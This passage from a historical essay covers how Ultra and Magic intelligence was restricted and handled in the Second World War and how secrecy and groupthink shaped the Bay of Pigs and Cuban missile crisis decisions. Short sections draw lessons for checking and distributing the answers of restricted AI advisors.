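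USCIB found a loophole in the provision for extra recipients. The US Third Army used it to add two more intelligence officers, and the Ninth Air Force added its chief weather officer and its chief flak officer, among others. These additions may have been a sensible correction. SRH-006, a postwar US Army review of its European commands, held in the NSA's records, found that job titles were a poor guide to who did the work, and that some approved officers had less use for Ultra than colleagues not on the list. Officers who had run the system recommended starting with only the commander and the intelligence chief, then adding others after watching the staff at work for a while.

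### Messages that nobody could keep

Small detachments handled Ultra for its recipients, outside the army's normal message system. These were the Special Liaison Units, under British control, and in the Pacific their American counterparts, the Special Security Officers. They held their own ciphers, deciphered each message, delivered it to the recipients and recorded every copy. Below army group level, they also had to collect and destroy the copies, normally as soon as the recipients had taken the necessary action. Recipients at operational commands could not carry a message outside their headquarters, and nobody could refer to one in a war diary. Where space allowed, recipients read and discussed Ultra in a room that nobody else could enter.

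A recipient who wanted to query a message, comment on it or send a summary to another recipient also had to use the Ultra channel. If he thought someone else should see a message, he could not forward it himself and had to ask the custodians to arrange it. The regulations did not limit what a recipient could ask about.

A summary that contained even one Ultra item generally came under all the Ultra restrictions, unless another source had supplied the same fact. The regulations therefore advised staff to keep Ultra apart from other intelligence wherever they could. This kept ordinary reports in circulation but made it harder to combine all the evidence about the enemy in one report.

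### Acting on a message without revealing it

If Ultra revealed a specific target on land or at sea, no unit could attack it until the Allies had sent out reconnaissance or arranged some other suitable cover. Under the regulations, a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk to the source.

A headquarters often had to pass Ultra information to a unit that was not allowed to know about Ultra, so it had to turn the information into an ordinary order. The order could not contain the precise time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship or unit that only Ultra had revealed. Pilots were the greatest worry because the enemy might capture and question them, so briefing officers could tell them only what they needed and what another source might have supplied.

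SRH-006 describes a case in which an early-morning signal showed that the Germans had a large number of vehicles in woods near the German town of Marburg. The chief of staff and the intelligence officer of the nearest American tactical air command read it and ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. To satisfy the rules, the order could have told the pilot to look for traffic around Marburg without mentioning the woods or the reason for the search. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and the command redirected a squadron of fighter-bombers that was already in the area. The squadron's orders needed to cite only the pilot's report, which the command could mention to anybody. By the end of the day, the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles, including tanks.

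The British used a similar method against the ships that supplied Axis forces in North Africa. Several sources reported on these ships, but only decrypts showed each one's cargo and exact route. Other decrypts showed what the Axis armies were short of, which was usually fuel. The navy and air force could therefore pick the ships whose loss would hurt the Axis most, and they sent aircraft to spot those ships before attacking. Mackenzie writes that once the enemy had noticed the aircraft, the Allies could use the decrypts fully.

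Cover could be more harmful than a reconnaissance flight. In March 1945 a decrypt revealed that two factories made all the ammunition for Germany's medium field howitzers on the Western Front. The US Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours. It also bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover, which endangered anyone there.

### Outsiders at headquarters

A general who will be blamed for losing a battle has a strong reason to use everything he knows. SRH-006 calls the temptation to use Ultra improperly "well-nigh irresistible" at times, and reports that daily reminders did not entirely cure it. The 1943 agreement already included safeguards against this. For intelligence from German cipher machines, it gave the officer in charge of a liaison unit direct access to the commander-in-chief to advise on security, and gave the head of the British codebreaking school the final decision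 on what went to commanders in the field.

American headquarters in Europe also had Ultra representatives, who interpreted the messages for the recipients and advised them on using the contents safely. Some 28 officers did this job at some point, and only two were regular soldiers. Most were lawyers, and the others included teachers, reporters and an engineer. DVIDS, a US military media service, describes one representative, a government lawyer named Gardner who learned to handle Ultra at Bletchley Park.

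The representatives belonged to the War Department and were on loan to the commands. Most of their reports praised this arrangement because it made the rules easier to enforce on officers who outranked them. They were not fully independent, since they worked under the command's intelligence chief and were subject to the command's discipline. They also had an obvious reason to favor their own status, and SRH-006 relies mainly on what they wrote. The British used their regular intelligence staff to process Ultra instead of such specialists. The review did not assess which system was better.

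The representatives were often most valuable when they prevented mistakes. In Normandy a captured German pilot said that his unit flew from near a town called Essay. An American intelligence officer who did not receive Ultra had never heard of an airfield there but knew of one at Lessay, and recommended bombing it. The Ultra representative advised against the attack because he remembered one decrypt that placed German fighters at Essay and another showing that the Germans had ploughed up the field at Lessay. Reconnaissance aircraft then photographed the area the prisoner had described and found the airfield at Essay, another known from decrypts, and a third that no decrypt had yet mentioned. The Americans attacked all three the next day. SRH-006 concludes that Ultra was more valuable as a check on other intelligence than as a separate source of operational information.

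A representative who worked alone in a locked van with the best source in the war could easily lose touch with the evidence from prisoners and photographs, or stop bothering with it. One representative warned colleagues not to treat Ultra as a "neatly packaged replacement for tedious work with other evidence". Colleagues also resented seeing an officer with a vague title such as "Russian Liaison" disappear into a room they could not enter. According to SRH-006, security aside, treating Ultra as a "separate profession" held back intelligence work in general.

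Custodians can also keep enforcing a rule after the reason for it has gone. In North Africa, where the Germans might have overrun an army's headquarters, the liaison units serving armies had to use one-time pads, sheets of random key that both ends use once and then destroy. Pads were safer than a cipher machine but much slower. By the European campaign the danger had largely passed, but the rule stayed, so the units closest to the fighting, which most needed speed, got the slowest service. The same number of staff could handle at least three times as many messages with a machine, and bad weather garbled the pad messages more. Some army groups, which had machines, even set up their headquarters level with or ahead of armies that were still using pads for fear of capture.

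Outside custodians also need a commander who will tolerate them. *Newly Declassified*, a polemical blog post by flyingpenguin about a history published by the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ, reports that General Douglas MacArthur's staff in the Pacific banned Ultra units from cooperating with each other and cut armies off from intelligence. If this is accurate, the custodians' direct lines to Washington and London did not give them enough power over a commander of MacArthur's standing.

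### What the secrecy cost

Mackenzie and USCIB disagree about how much the restrictions hindered the Allies. Mackenzie wrote that the Allies "constantly" had to deny commands the chance to act effectively because the action might have exposed the source. USCIB judged the late-war rules sound and thought they allowed the maximum use of the intelligence.

Both may be right, but about different years. An army can easily find cover for what it knows when it has plenty of aircraft, prisoners and photographs that could have supplied the information. During one period late in the war, Allied airmen attacked villages behind the German front every day, so a headquarters could act on a decrypt about a particular village by adding it to the list of targets. In 1941 Britain had far fewer ways to explain a well-aimed attack. Attacks that never happened leave few records, so the lost opportunities are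 hard to count properly.

The battle for Crete in May 1941 shows how hard it is to judge the effect of the secrecy rules even in one case. General Bernard Freyberg had detailed warning of a German airborne invasion and still lost the island. Churchill had the warning disguised as secret service reports. Freyberg's son Paul later argued in a biography that the secrecy rules had stopped his father from moving troops to the vital airfield at Maleme. The historian Antony Beevor instead blames Freyberg's misreading of the intelligence, which led him to prepare for a large landing from the sea. If Beevor is right, someone like the later Ultra representatives would have helped more than looser rules.

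Secrecy also damaged trust between allies. French troops fought under an American army group in 1944 and 1945, but the Americans did not tell them about Ultra. The Americans estimated that the German force facing the French had about a quarter of the French army's strength, while the French believed it had four times their strength. The French protested for about six months, but the Americans could not show them the evidence. The French came to trust the estimates only after months of experience.

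Before German bombers attacked Coventry on 14 November 1940, decrypts had revealed that a major raid was coming but had not identified the city as the target. Churchill expected the bombers over London, and that afternoon he turned back to the capital on his way to the country. In 1974 F. W. Winterbotham, who had helped to set up the liaison units, claimed in *The Ultra Secret* that Churchill had known the target from decrypts and let the attack happen to protect the source. This is the most famous story about the harm done by keeping Ultra secret, but it is a myth. F. H. Hinsley, who wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, found no decision to sacrifice the city.

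### The leak that did no harm at the time

Germany never learned that the Allies were reading Enigma on a large scale. Its navy investigated the security of its ciphers more than once and each time decided they were safe. USCIB reports that the Germans attributed their submarine losses in the Atlantic to new Allied equipment for detecting targets at long range. The US Navy had encouraged this sort of mistake by telling its own commanders at sea that the submarine positions came from direction finding, which locates a transmitter from its radio signals. The rules on cover helped keep the secret, but so did Germany's misplaced confidence in Enigma.

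The secret did reach Moscow through John Cairncross, a British official and Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943. He passed decrypts to the Soviet Union, including some about German preparations for the battle of Kursk. He is usually counted among the Cambridge Five, a group of Soviet spies who had studied at Cambridge University. TheCollector's *What Is SIGINT?* lists that group among the sympathisers who supplied much of the Soviet Union's signals intelligence.

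Cairncross worked where the decrypts were produced, so the rules for generals and their staffs did not restrict him. His leak to the Soviet Union did not end Ultra, mainly because the Soviets were also fighting Germany and did not want to warn it. A spy for Germany with the same access could have ended Ultra in a week. Judging the system only by whether the Germans changed their codes would have missed Cairncross's leak.

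### Rules for acting on an AI advisor's answer

The reconnaissance rule existed to deceive the enemy, but it also meant that somebody looked at the woods near Marburg before anyone bombed them. An organisation with an AI advisor could adopt the rule for that second reason. Before acting on an important answer, its staff would have to confirm the central fact from a source independent of the model. The confirmation has to be real, unlike the "manufactured" agents' reports on USCIB's list of approved disguises, which could hide a decrypt but could not show that it was wrong.

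The example of the Ultra representatives also suggests who might enforce such a rule. A minister's own staff will find it hard to tell the minister to wait, so the job could go to someone employed by another body who knows the model's typical mistakes and can appeal to someone above the minister. This person would need regular contact with the ordinary analysts and a date for reviewing each restriction, or the problems of the locked van and the one-time pads would recur.

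Most of the other Ultra rules do not apply to AI models, because Ultra worked only as long as the enemy did not know it existed. Everyone knows that Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra exist. A foreign government that discovers its rival is consulting one of them may try to mislead the model with false information, but it cannot shut off the advice by changing a code. There is therefore much less reason to disguise where a recommendation came from, and some reason to disclose it. An officer who isn't told that an order came from a model will probably assume that experienced people worked it out, and won't think to ask whether anyone checked the model's answer.

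## Magic before Pearl Harbor: too few readers and no analyst

Ultra's custodians could explain a decrypt to the general who received it. The US government had a comparable source on Japan, known as Magic, and guarded it closely, but in 1941 it gave nobody in Washington the job of explaining the decrypts to their readers. American officials had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year when Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii on 7 December, killing 2,403 people.

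### What Magic was

Magic was the cover name for Japanese diplomatic messages that the US Army and Navy intercepted and decrypted. For the most important ones, Japan and its embassies used a cipher machine that the Americans called Purple. A small army team spent more than a year working out how the machine must operate. In September 1940 Genevieve Grotjan, a 26-year-old statistician on the team, found the pattern that proved its theory. A colleague then built two working copies of the machine for $684.65.

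By late 1941 the codebreakers could read most Purple messages within hours. Messages to and from Japan's consulates, including the one in Honolulu, often used other codes. Messages in the harder of these codes took about a week to reach a reader after interception, and the Americans never solved 10 to 15% of them. They could make out only 10 to 15% of each message in JN-25, the Japanese navy's main code. The codebreaking historian David Kahn gives these figures in a 1991 article on HistoryNet. Washington therefore learned a great deal from Magic about what Japan's diplomats knew, but the Japanese navy had not told the diplomats about Pearl Harbor.

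### Fourteen copies and a locked briefcase

The codebreakers solved and translated 50 to 75 messages a day. Army and navy intelligence officers then chose which to distribute, usually no more than 25 a day, according to HistoryNet's profile of Alfred McCormack, a lawyer who later reformed the system. Typists made 14 copies of each, some for the files. The readers were the president, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, the professional heads of the army and navy, their chiefs of war plans, and a few intelligence officers.

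An officer brought the messages in a locked briefcase, pointed out the critical ones and explained obscure references. Most messages came without written analysis. The officer then took the papers back and burned them, so a reader who wanted to compare a message with one from the week before had to do it from memory.

The system depended on very few people. On the evening of 6 December, Japan was sending its embassy a 14-part message that ended its negotiations with the United States. Johnson's *Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor*, an article for the National Security Agency's journal, describes Lieutenant Commander Alwin Kramer delivering it around Washington at night in a car driven by his wife. Nobody got the first 13 parts to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, or Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, that evening. Another message told the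 ambassadors to deliver the reply at 1 pm on 7 December, which was early morning in Hawaii. Marshall ordered a warning to the Pacific commands as soon as he saw this second message, but the warning arrived in Hawaii after the attack. The army could not reach Hawaii by radio, and the officer in charge of sending the warning had not told Marshall so.

The president needed no clearance to read Magic, but he depended on the officers who held the papers to bring them, and sometimes they didn't. After somebody found a Magic decrypt in a wastebasket in the Oval Office, the army stopped sending Roosevelt the full texts for several months. In November 1941 he went without Magic for a few days because of a bureaucratic mix-up, and had to ask for it.

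Despite this caution, the couriers kept no record showing who had seen which message. If a senior officer later denied having read something, the junior officer who had delivered it could not prove otherwise. The later rules for Ultra corrected this by requiring the liaison units to record every copy.

### Who was not on the list

Colonel Hayes Kroner ran the intelligence branch of the army's intelligence division but was not allowed to see Magic, even though one of his subordinates, Colonel Rufus Bratton, delivered it to other people. The FBI, which was responsible for catching spies in the United States, was also left out. In February 1941 Tokyo sent its Washington embassy a detailed outline of the information its spies should collect in America, and nobody told the FBI. Both examples come from the 1946 report of a congressional inquiry, as quoted in *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946),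 a study by the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's immediate predecessor.

The most serious omissions were in Hawaii. Admiral Husband Kimmel commanded the Pacific Fleet there, and General Walter Short commanded the army forces that were supposed to protect it. The army sent Short no Magic because it did not trust its own codes to carry the messages safely. Its intelligence chief thought the navy would pass on anything important.

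The navy did send Kimmel some of the material in paraphrase. In the spring of 1941, Germany warned Japan that its diplomatic messages were not secure. Japan went on using the same system, but the scare led Washington to reduce distribution. According to the historian John Costello, whose account Johnson summarises, Stark decided not to give Kimmel Magic and from then on sent him only vague summaries. But Stark and Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, the navy's chief of war plans, both testified that they had thought Kimmel was receiving it. The two accounts of Stark are hard to reconcile, but on either one, the navy's leaders did not make sure that the commander of their largest fleet had what he needed.

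### The messages about ships in harbour

On 24 September 1941 Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships were in each. The Americans intercepted the message but did not decrypt it until October, because they had too much work and consular codes had low priority.

The navy's chief codebreaker, Laurance Safford, thought Tokyo's request was important. In Johnson's account, Safford wrote a report for Kimmel bluntly warning of a possible attack. But Turner had taken control of what intelligence the navy sent out, and after a bitter dispute he prevailed, so the report never went to Hawaii. Other officers had less alarming explanations for the request. They thought it might be preparation for sabotage, a way to shorten the consulate's telegrams, or just another example of how thorough Japanese intelligence was.

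On 15 November Tokyo told the consulate that relations with the United States were "most critical" and asked for reports twice a week, at irregular times, on the ships in harbour. The US navy decoded that message on 3 December. Anyone who read it had to connect it with a sheet of paper that a courier had taken away in October. Tokyo also asked about some of the fleet's defences, but the Americans didn't translate that message until after the attack.

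Individually, these messages did not obviously stand out. Japan's consulates also reported on ships in the Philippines, Panama, San Francisco, San Diego and Seattle. From 1 August to 6 December, the Americans intercepted 59 messages about ship movements in the Philippines and 20 about Hawaii. A reader who counted them would have expected an attack on the Philippines, and Japan did attack the Philippines on the same day as Hawaii. An analyst with the whole file could instead have asked whether Tokyo had wanted any other harbour divided up in the same way.

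Nobody had the job of interpreting Magic. The codebreakers just decrypted and translated it. In army intelligence, only Bratton seems to have tried to combine the sources on the Far East, and he had time only for an occasional short note to readers. The historian Robert Ferrell thought that because Magic went to all the top officials, evaluating it had become "nobody's business".

### What the inquiries concluded

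The first full inquiry reported in January 1942 and put nearly all the blame on Kimmel and Short. Army and navy boards later criticised Marshall and Stark as well, but the government kept the boards' reports secret during the war. The Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), made up of ten members of Congress, dealt most directly with distribution. It wrote in one heading that restricting secrets to a minimum number of officials is often necessary but should not go so far that it damages the organisation's work.

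The committee thought officials had treated the fact that they could read Japan's codes as more important than anything they learned from them. It pointed out that many technicians, translators and clerks already knew the secret, and that ranking officials deserved at least as much trust. The Oval Office wastebasket is some evidence against this, since people who handle secrets all day may well be more careful with them than a busy official. The committee's stronger suggestion was that Washington could have sent field commanders what mattered as estimates, reworded to hide the source, though it accepted that sending them all the Magic messages would have been unwise.

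The committee still placed the main responsibility on the commanders in Hawaii, partly because of how they had handled the warnings they did receive. Between 3 and 6 December, Kimmel learned on four occasions that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes and secret papers. Nearly all the witnesses considered this the clearest sign during those days that war was close. Kimmel did not consider the information vital and did not tell Short, who testified that it would have affected him "more than any other matter". There is some evidence that Short heard about it from his own staff anyway. The committee concluded that commanders should in future receive crucial intelligence with the best available estimate of its meaning.

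The Central Intelligence Group agreed that distribution had failed, both between Washington and Hawaii and between the army and navy in Hawaii. It listed excessive restriction among the committee's major conclusions, along with the need for more central control of intelligence. The group had an interest in the second conclusion, because President Truman had set it up that January to coordinate intelligence centrally. Its study relies on the committee's evidence, so it adds little independent support.

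Almost fifty years later the Defense Department reviewed the case again, after the commanders' families asked for both men to be advanced on the retired list to the highest rank they had held. In *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short*, Dorn (1995) found that many people shared responsibility. Washington had not passed on Tokyo's questions about the ships, which might have suggested that Hawaii was a target. But Kimmel and Short had received war warnings on 27 November and knew enough to be more alert than they were. Kimmel also knew that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese aircraft carriers. He had too few aircraft to search in every direction, but he could have posted cruisers and destroyers as lookouts and did not. Dorn thought that better precautions might not have prevented the attack but could have reduced the losses.

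### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the best-known argument against blaming a shortage of information. She argued that the Americans had messages that pointed to the attack, which she called signals, but could not pick them out from the misleading or irrelevant ones, which she called noise. If she was right, putting more people on the Magic list would have given more people the same confusing pile of messages.

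David Kahn, in the HistoryNet article, goes further and says there were no true signals. Japan never sent a message that mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, either to its diplomats or by radio to the ships that carried it out. He regards the request to divide up the harbour as significant only in hindsight. He also notes that the American forces in the Philippines had a copy of the Purple machine, and Japan surprised them anyway. This is good evidence that access to Magic would not have been enough to save the fleet.

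In *Pearl Harbor Revisited*, a history published by the National Security Agency, Parker (2013) argues that the navy's codebreakers should have concentrated on JN-25 instead of diplomatic traffic. Parker studied naval messages that the Americans intercepted before the attack but did not translate until 1945, and he believes they clearly showed Japan assembling a large carrier force for a target far from Southeast Asia. David Kahn thinks this is hindsight too. Even if Parker is right, no distribution list could have helped, because nobody had decrypted the messages before the attack.

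These arguments make it unlikely that wider distribution would have revealed the time and place of the attack. They are a much weaker excuse for the lack of an analyst, because separating signals from noise is an analyst's job. Johnson accepts that Wohlstetter's description fits 1941, but attributes the noise largely to officials carrying unconnected scraps around Washington in bags. And a commander does not need to know the date and target to post more lookouts. Sending Kimmel the harbour messages with Safford's warning attached would have given him another reason to do so, though his response to news of the burned codes suggests he might have ignored this too.

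### The Special Branch

On 31 December 1941 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two advisers discussed whether the army had made full use of Magic. They weren't sure, and decided to ask McCormack, a partner in a large New York law firm. His work had trained him to find patterns in thousands of pages of documents.

McCormack spent two months studying the old messages and how the army handled them. He found that the codebreakers and the intelligence officers belonged to separate chains of command, and that the intelligence officers did not say what they needed from the codebreakers. He also objected to sending raw messages to busy people. He wrote that the real job was to study the material alongside outside information, follow up its leads, and "bring out of it the intelligence that did not appear on the surface".

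In May 1942 the army set up the Special Branch to do this. Colonel Carter Clarke, a regular officer who knew how to get things done in the army, ran it with McCormack as his deputy. Over the next year and a half it grew to about 100 officers and 300 civilians. They sifted through a few hundred messages a week at first and a few thousand by 1943, and checked the important ones against earlier messages and other sources. Most days they produced a *Magic Summary* of about ten pages, in which they explained whether a message differed from earlier ones and how it compared with others from the same day.

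The *Summary* went to about 23 offices, compared with 14 copies of each message before the attack. The distribution list grew much less than the staff who studied the messages. Couriers still took the *Summary* back after each reader finished, and the branch burned every copy not needed for the record. It also kept careful notes of who had seen what.

The branch had its own weaknesses. One of its officers estimated that 85% of them were lawyers, and people with the same training may well overlook the same things. The army and navy also agreed to try to limit Roosevelt's reading to the summaries. This saved him time, but he now depended on McCormack's staff to decide what was important and had no easy way to notice what they left out.

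### The *Chicago Tribune* and the fear of leaks

The people who had kept the Magic list short were right that the secret could escape. In May 1942, American codebreakers worked out from JN-25 that the Japanese navy was about to attack Midway, an island north-west of Hawaii, and in early June the US Navy won a major victory there. On 7 June the *Chicago Tribune* reported on its front page that the US Navy had known the Japanese plan in advance, and described the enemy fleet in detail, naming individual ships. Its reporter, Stanley Johnston, had seen a secret message about the Japanese force while travelling on a navy transport with officers who had survived the sinking of an aircraft carrier.

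The government asked a grand jury to bring charges, but the navy would not explain to the jurors why the story was so damaging, because that would have revealed the codebreaking. The jury declined to indict anyone. Japan does not seem to have noticed the story. It changed its naval code again that August, but it did this regularly.

Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, had sent the leaked message to the commanders who needed it for the battle. Hawaii had lacked this kind of distribution in 1941. Sharing the message helped the navy win at Midway, but it also put the secret on a ship that was carrying a journalist.

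The danger continued for the rest of the war. During the 1944 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Thomas Dewey, learned that the government had been reading Japanese messages before Pearl Harbor. He could have used this against Roosevelt, but an emissary from Marshall persuaded him not to. By then Magic was also an excellent source on Germany, because Japan's ambassador in Berlin reported to Tokyo on his talks with Hitler and his tour of Germany's defences on the Atlantic coast.

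### Starting the list from the task

A gatekeeper who thinks mainly about secrecy tends to start with the most senior people and stop as soon as possible. Such a list can omit the person who has to act, as the Magic list omitted Kimmel and the first list for Claude Mythos omitted CISA in April 2026. The committee proposed starting from the work instead, by including everyone whose responsibility "cannot adequately and intelligently be discharged without" the secret. One way to apply this to a restricted AI advisor is to write down answers it might give and identify who would have to act on each. For an answer about ships in Pearl Harbor, that would include Kimmel.

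Officials who consult an AI advisor in separate sessions could be in much the same position as the readers of 1941. Each would see a few answers, and none would know what answers the others had received. Someone would need to read the answers together, check them against other evidence, and explain what they mean as a whole. That person would also need a way to warn someone who is not on the list. Safford had read the harbour message and written his warning, but he could not send it without Turner's agreement.

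## Cuba in 1961 and 1962: secrecy and groupthink in a small circle

In April 1961 the CIA landed about 1,500 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro's government. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. The CIA had kept the plan from people who could have judged it, much as Washington, before Pearl Harbor, had kept a source from people who could have interpreted it. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy and many of the same advisers again met in secret, to decide how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and this time they got the missiles removed without a war. The psychologist Irving Janis built much of his theory of groupthink on the contrast between the two decisions.

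### A landing that depended on an uprising

In March 1960 President Eisenhower approved a CIA programme to train small teams of exiles to slip into Cuba and lead guerrillas. Air drops to the resistance mostly failed, Castro's police grew more effective, and the Soviet bloc sent him large shipments of arms. By November the CIA had switched to planning an invasion. The exile brigade would seize and hold a strip of coast, and the planners hoped the shock would set off defections and a general revolt. Without a revolt, the brigade's 1,500 men would face an army of 32,000 and a militia of 200,000.

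Kennedy wanted Castro gone but did not want the landing to look American. On 11 March 1961 he rejected a plan to land near the town of Trinidad as too spectacular, and four days later the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs instead. Trinidad was close to the Escambray mountains, where a beaten force could have joined the guerrillas, whereas the new site was a coastal strip with a swamp behind it.

Senior officials held on to the comforting belief that the brigade could turn to guerrilla warfare if it lost the beach. They did so even after Richard Bissell, the CIA's head of covert operations, told Kennedy on 29 March that the whole force would have to withdraw if the landing failed, as the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* records. According to the CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961), the brigade never trained for guerrilla warfare as a unit, partly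 because such training would have hurt morale. The brigade's leaders agreed to discuss the fallback with nobody below battalion commander, "to avoid defeatist talk".

On the evening before the landing, Kennedy cancelled the air strikes that were supposed to destroy the rest of Castro's air force. The surviving planes knocked out two supply ships the next morning, and the brigade ran out of ammunition. Castro took nearly 1,200 prisoners.

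### Who was told

Bissell's directorate ran the CIA's covert operations, and a separate directorate under Robert Amory did its analysis. In *Robert Amory, Jr. Oral History Interview* (1966), Amory explained that the agency traditionally treated operations as strictly the business of Bissell's side. He said that earlier operations had been small, and that the fewer people who knew about them, the better. Amory also thought that Bissell, a personal friend, wanted to control everything himself. Bissell picked a few of Amory's specialists and swore them to secrecy, though they hinted to Amory at what was going on.

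Amory, who knew something about amphibious warfare, was the CIA's duty officer on the Sunday before the landing. When he asked Allen Dulles, the agency's director, what to do if anything came up, Dulles said that Amory had nothing to do with it. Amory read the cables from Uruguay and Nigeria, then went home and played five sets of tennis.

The Office of National Estimates, under Sherman Kent, drafted the government's formal estimates. *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation* (Kirkpatrick, 1961), the CIA's internal inquiry, mentions only one person from that office, an admiral, among those briefed on the plan. Yet by April 1961, 588 people worked in the branch that ran the operation, not counting the air crews and much of the support staff. The list of those briefed was therefore long, but most people on it were working to make the landing happen.

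Secrecy rules also kept information from some of the project's own staff. The head of its intelligence-collection section had no clearance for aerial photographs and could not enter the project's war room. The Miami base was running agents in Cuba, but none of its 160 staff were cleared to see the photographs.

Officials at White House meetings usually received papers at the start and handed them back at the end. The Cuba Study Group (1961), which Kennedy set up under General Maxwell Taylor to investigate the failure, found that senior officials had directed the operation without considering written operational plans or arranging to record their decisions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed forces, received the final plan only orally. Edward R. Murrow, who ran the government's overseas information service, learned of the landing from a *New York Times* reporter.

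The secrecy did more to keep the plan from sceptics than from Cuba. American newspapers had been reporting on the recruitment and training of the exiles for more than three months. A military team that inspected the brigade in February put the odds against surprise at 85 to 15. The brigade surprised the defenders on the beach, but Castro had had plenty of time to prepare for an invasion somewhere.

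### What the estimates said about an uprising

In December 1960 the official estimate was that organised opposition in Cuba was too weak to threaten Castro seriously, and that nothing in Cuban politics was likely to turn public opinion sharply against him. Kirkpatrick found that the latest studies by the estimators and the current-intelligence office were a clear warning that the plan needed a calm reappraisal.

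The planners had more hopeful figures. On 11 March 1961, they counted 1,200 guerrillas and 1,000 other resisters. A CIA paper of 16 March, now in the National Archives, put the active resistance at 2,500 to 3,000 people and predicted that if a well-armed force gained a foothold, 25% of Cubans would actively support it and at most 20% would oppose it. By 12 April, the planners were writing of nearly 7,000 insurgents. Kirkpatrick suspected that the April figure included people who merely disliked Castro, and he found no evidence that significant numbers would or could join the invaders.

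The planners did use the estimators' work, but selectively. Kent's office had concluded that Castro's hold on the country was tightening. According to Amory, Bissell repeatedly cited this to Kennedy to argue that it was now or never. But Castro's tightening hold also made a popular uprising less likely, and the plan depended on one. An estimator at those meetings could have pointed this out. Bissell did not have to alter the estimate or pressure anyone who wrote it, because he was the one who explained it to the president.

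### October 1962

Kennedy was restricting intelligence about Cuba before anybody had found a missile there. On 11 October 1962 John McCone, who had replaced Dulles, showed Kennedy photographs of crates that probably held Soviet bombers. By McCone's account, Kennedy asked him to withhold the information until after the congressional elections, which were less than four weeks away, and then asked him to suppress any more that came in. McCone objected that this was extremely dangerous.

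They put intelligence on offensive weapons in Cuba into a compartment with the code word PSALM. Only the president's advisers and a minimum number of experts would receive all of it. Military commands would hear nothing unless somebody on the list decided to tell them. The elections were part of the motive, which was not very creditable, and the restriction risked leaving commanders as badly informed as Admiral Kimmel had been in Hawaii. But McCone had made sure that the people who would have to advise on the problem could see the evidence.

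A U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the results two days later. He gathered a group of advisers that became known as the Executive Committee, or ExComm. It met in secret for almost a week before he told the public. By then the *New York Times* had most of the story, and Kennedy had to ask the paper to wait.

On the first day most of the group, including Kennedy, leaned towards bombing the missile sites. The group brought in people from outside the president's usual circle, such as Llewellyn Thompson, until recently the ambassador in Moscow, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state. Later in the week it split into teams, one arguing for a naval blockade and another for an air strike. Each team wrote out its plan, including a draft of the president's speech and what to do if things went wrong. The teams then swapped papers, criticised each other's,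 and answered the criticisms of their own. Kennedy missed several meetings to keep up his campaign appearances. His brother Robert, the attorney general, later wrote that people spoke more freely without him.

Kennedy chose the blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. Later evidence has made the story less flattering. Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and on the tapes his brother is more warlike than in the memoir. The settlement included a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, which Kennedy worked out with about eight advisers and hid from the rest of ExComm. Good procedure also couldn't make up for missing intelligence. Nobody in the group knew that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion.

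Kent's office had been right about Castro's strength, but in September 1962 it wrongly judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba. McCone disagreed with that judgment. The case for including independent analysts in a secret decision therefore can't depend on their always being right.

### Janis's theory

Janis asked why intelligent people had approved the Bay of Pigs plan, and he blamed groupthink. He thought that cohesion was the main condition for groupthink but not enough by itself. The risk grew if the group was cut off from outsiders, had a leader who made his preference known, lacked a regular method for weighing options, or drew its members from similar backgrounds. Stress also raised the risk, especially after a recent failure or when nobody could see a better option than the leader's.

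Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group can't fail and don't question its morality. They explain away warnings and dismiss the enemy as weak, stupid or evil. They keep their doubts to themselves, treat silence as agreement, and pressure anyone who objects. Some appoint themselves "mindguards", who protect the leader from unwelcome information. Janis's best example of a mindguard was Robert Kennedy, who took the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger aside and told him to stop opposing the Bay of Pigs landing. Schlesinger had put his objections to the president in writing but said little in the meetings, and later reproached himself for not speaking up.

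The remedies are mostly procedural. The leader should hold back his own view at first and ask every member to voice doubts. The group should divide into subgroups, bring in outside experts, and have members test its ideas on trusted colleagues. Someone should play devil's advocate, a role that Israel later gave to a permanent intelligence unit. Separate teams should work on the same question, and the group should carefully study its rival's warning signals. After reaching a decision, the group should meet again to air remaining doubts.

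Several of these remedies describe what ExComm did. Janis used the missile crisis as his example of a group that avoided groupthink, so ExComm's success isn't an independent test of his advice.

### Testing the theory

The idea of groupthink spread much faster than evidence for it accumulated. Journalists and textbook writers took it up at once, and in 2004 a US Senate committee used it to explain the errors about Iraq's weapons. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, the psychologists Marlene Turner and Anthony Pratkanis asked why so few people had tested the idea.

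A 1979 study by Philip Tetlock, summarised in Esser's *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (1998), was one of the better early tests of groupthink. It compared leaders' public statements in cases that Janis had classed as groupthink, including the Bay of Pigs, with their statements in cases he admired, including the missile crisis. In the groupthink cases, leaders spoke about policy in simpler terms and praised their own side more, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that they would be harsher about their opponents, but they were not. The study's support for the theory is fairly weak, because a public speech may reveal little about a private meeting, and Janis knew how each case had ended when he classified it. Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* found that more groupthink went with poorer decision-making across three of Kennedy's crises, but two of the three were cases Janis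 had started from.

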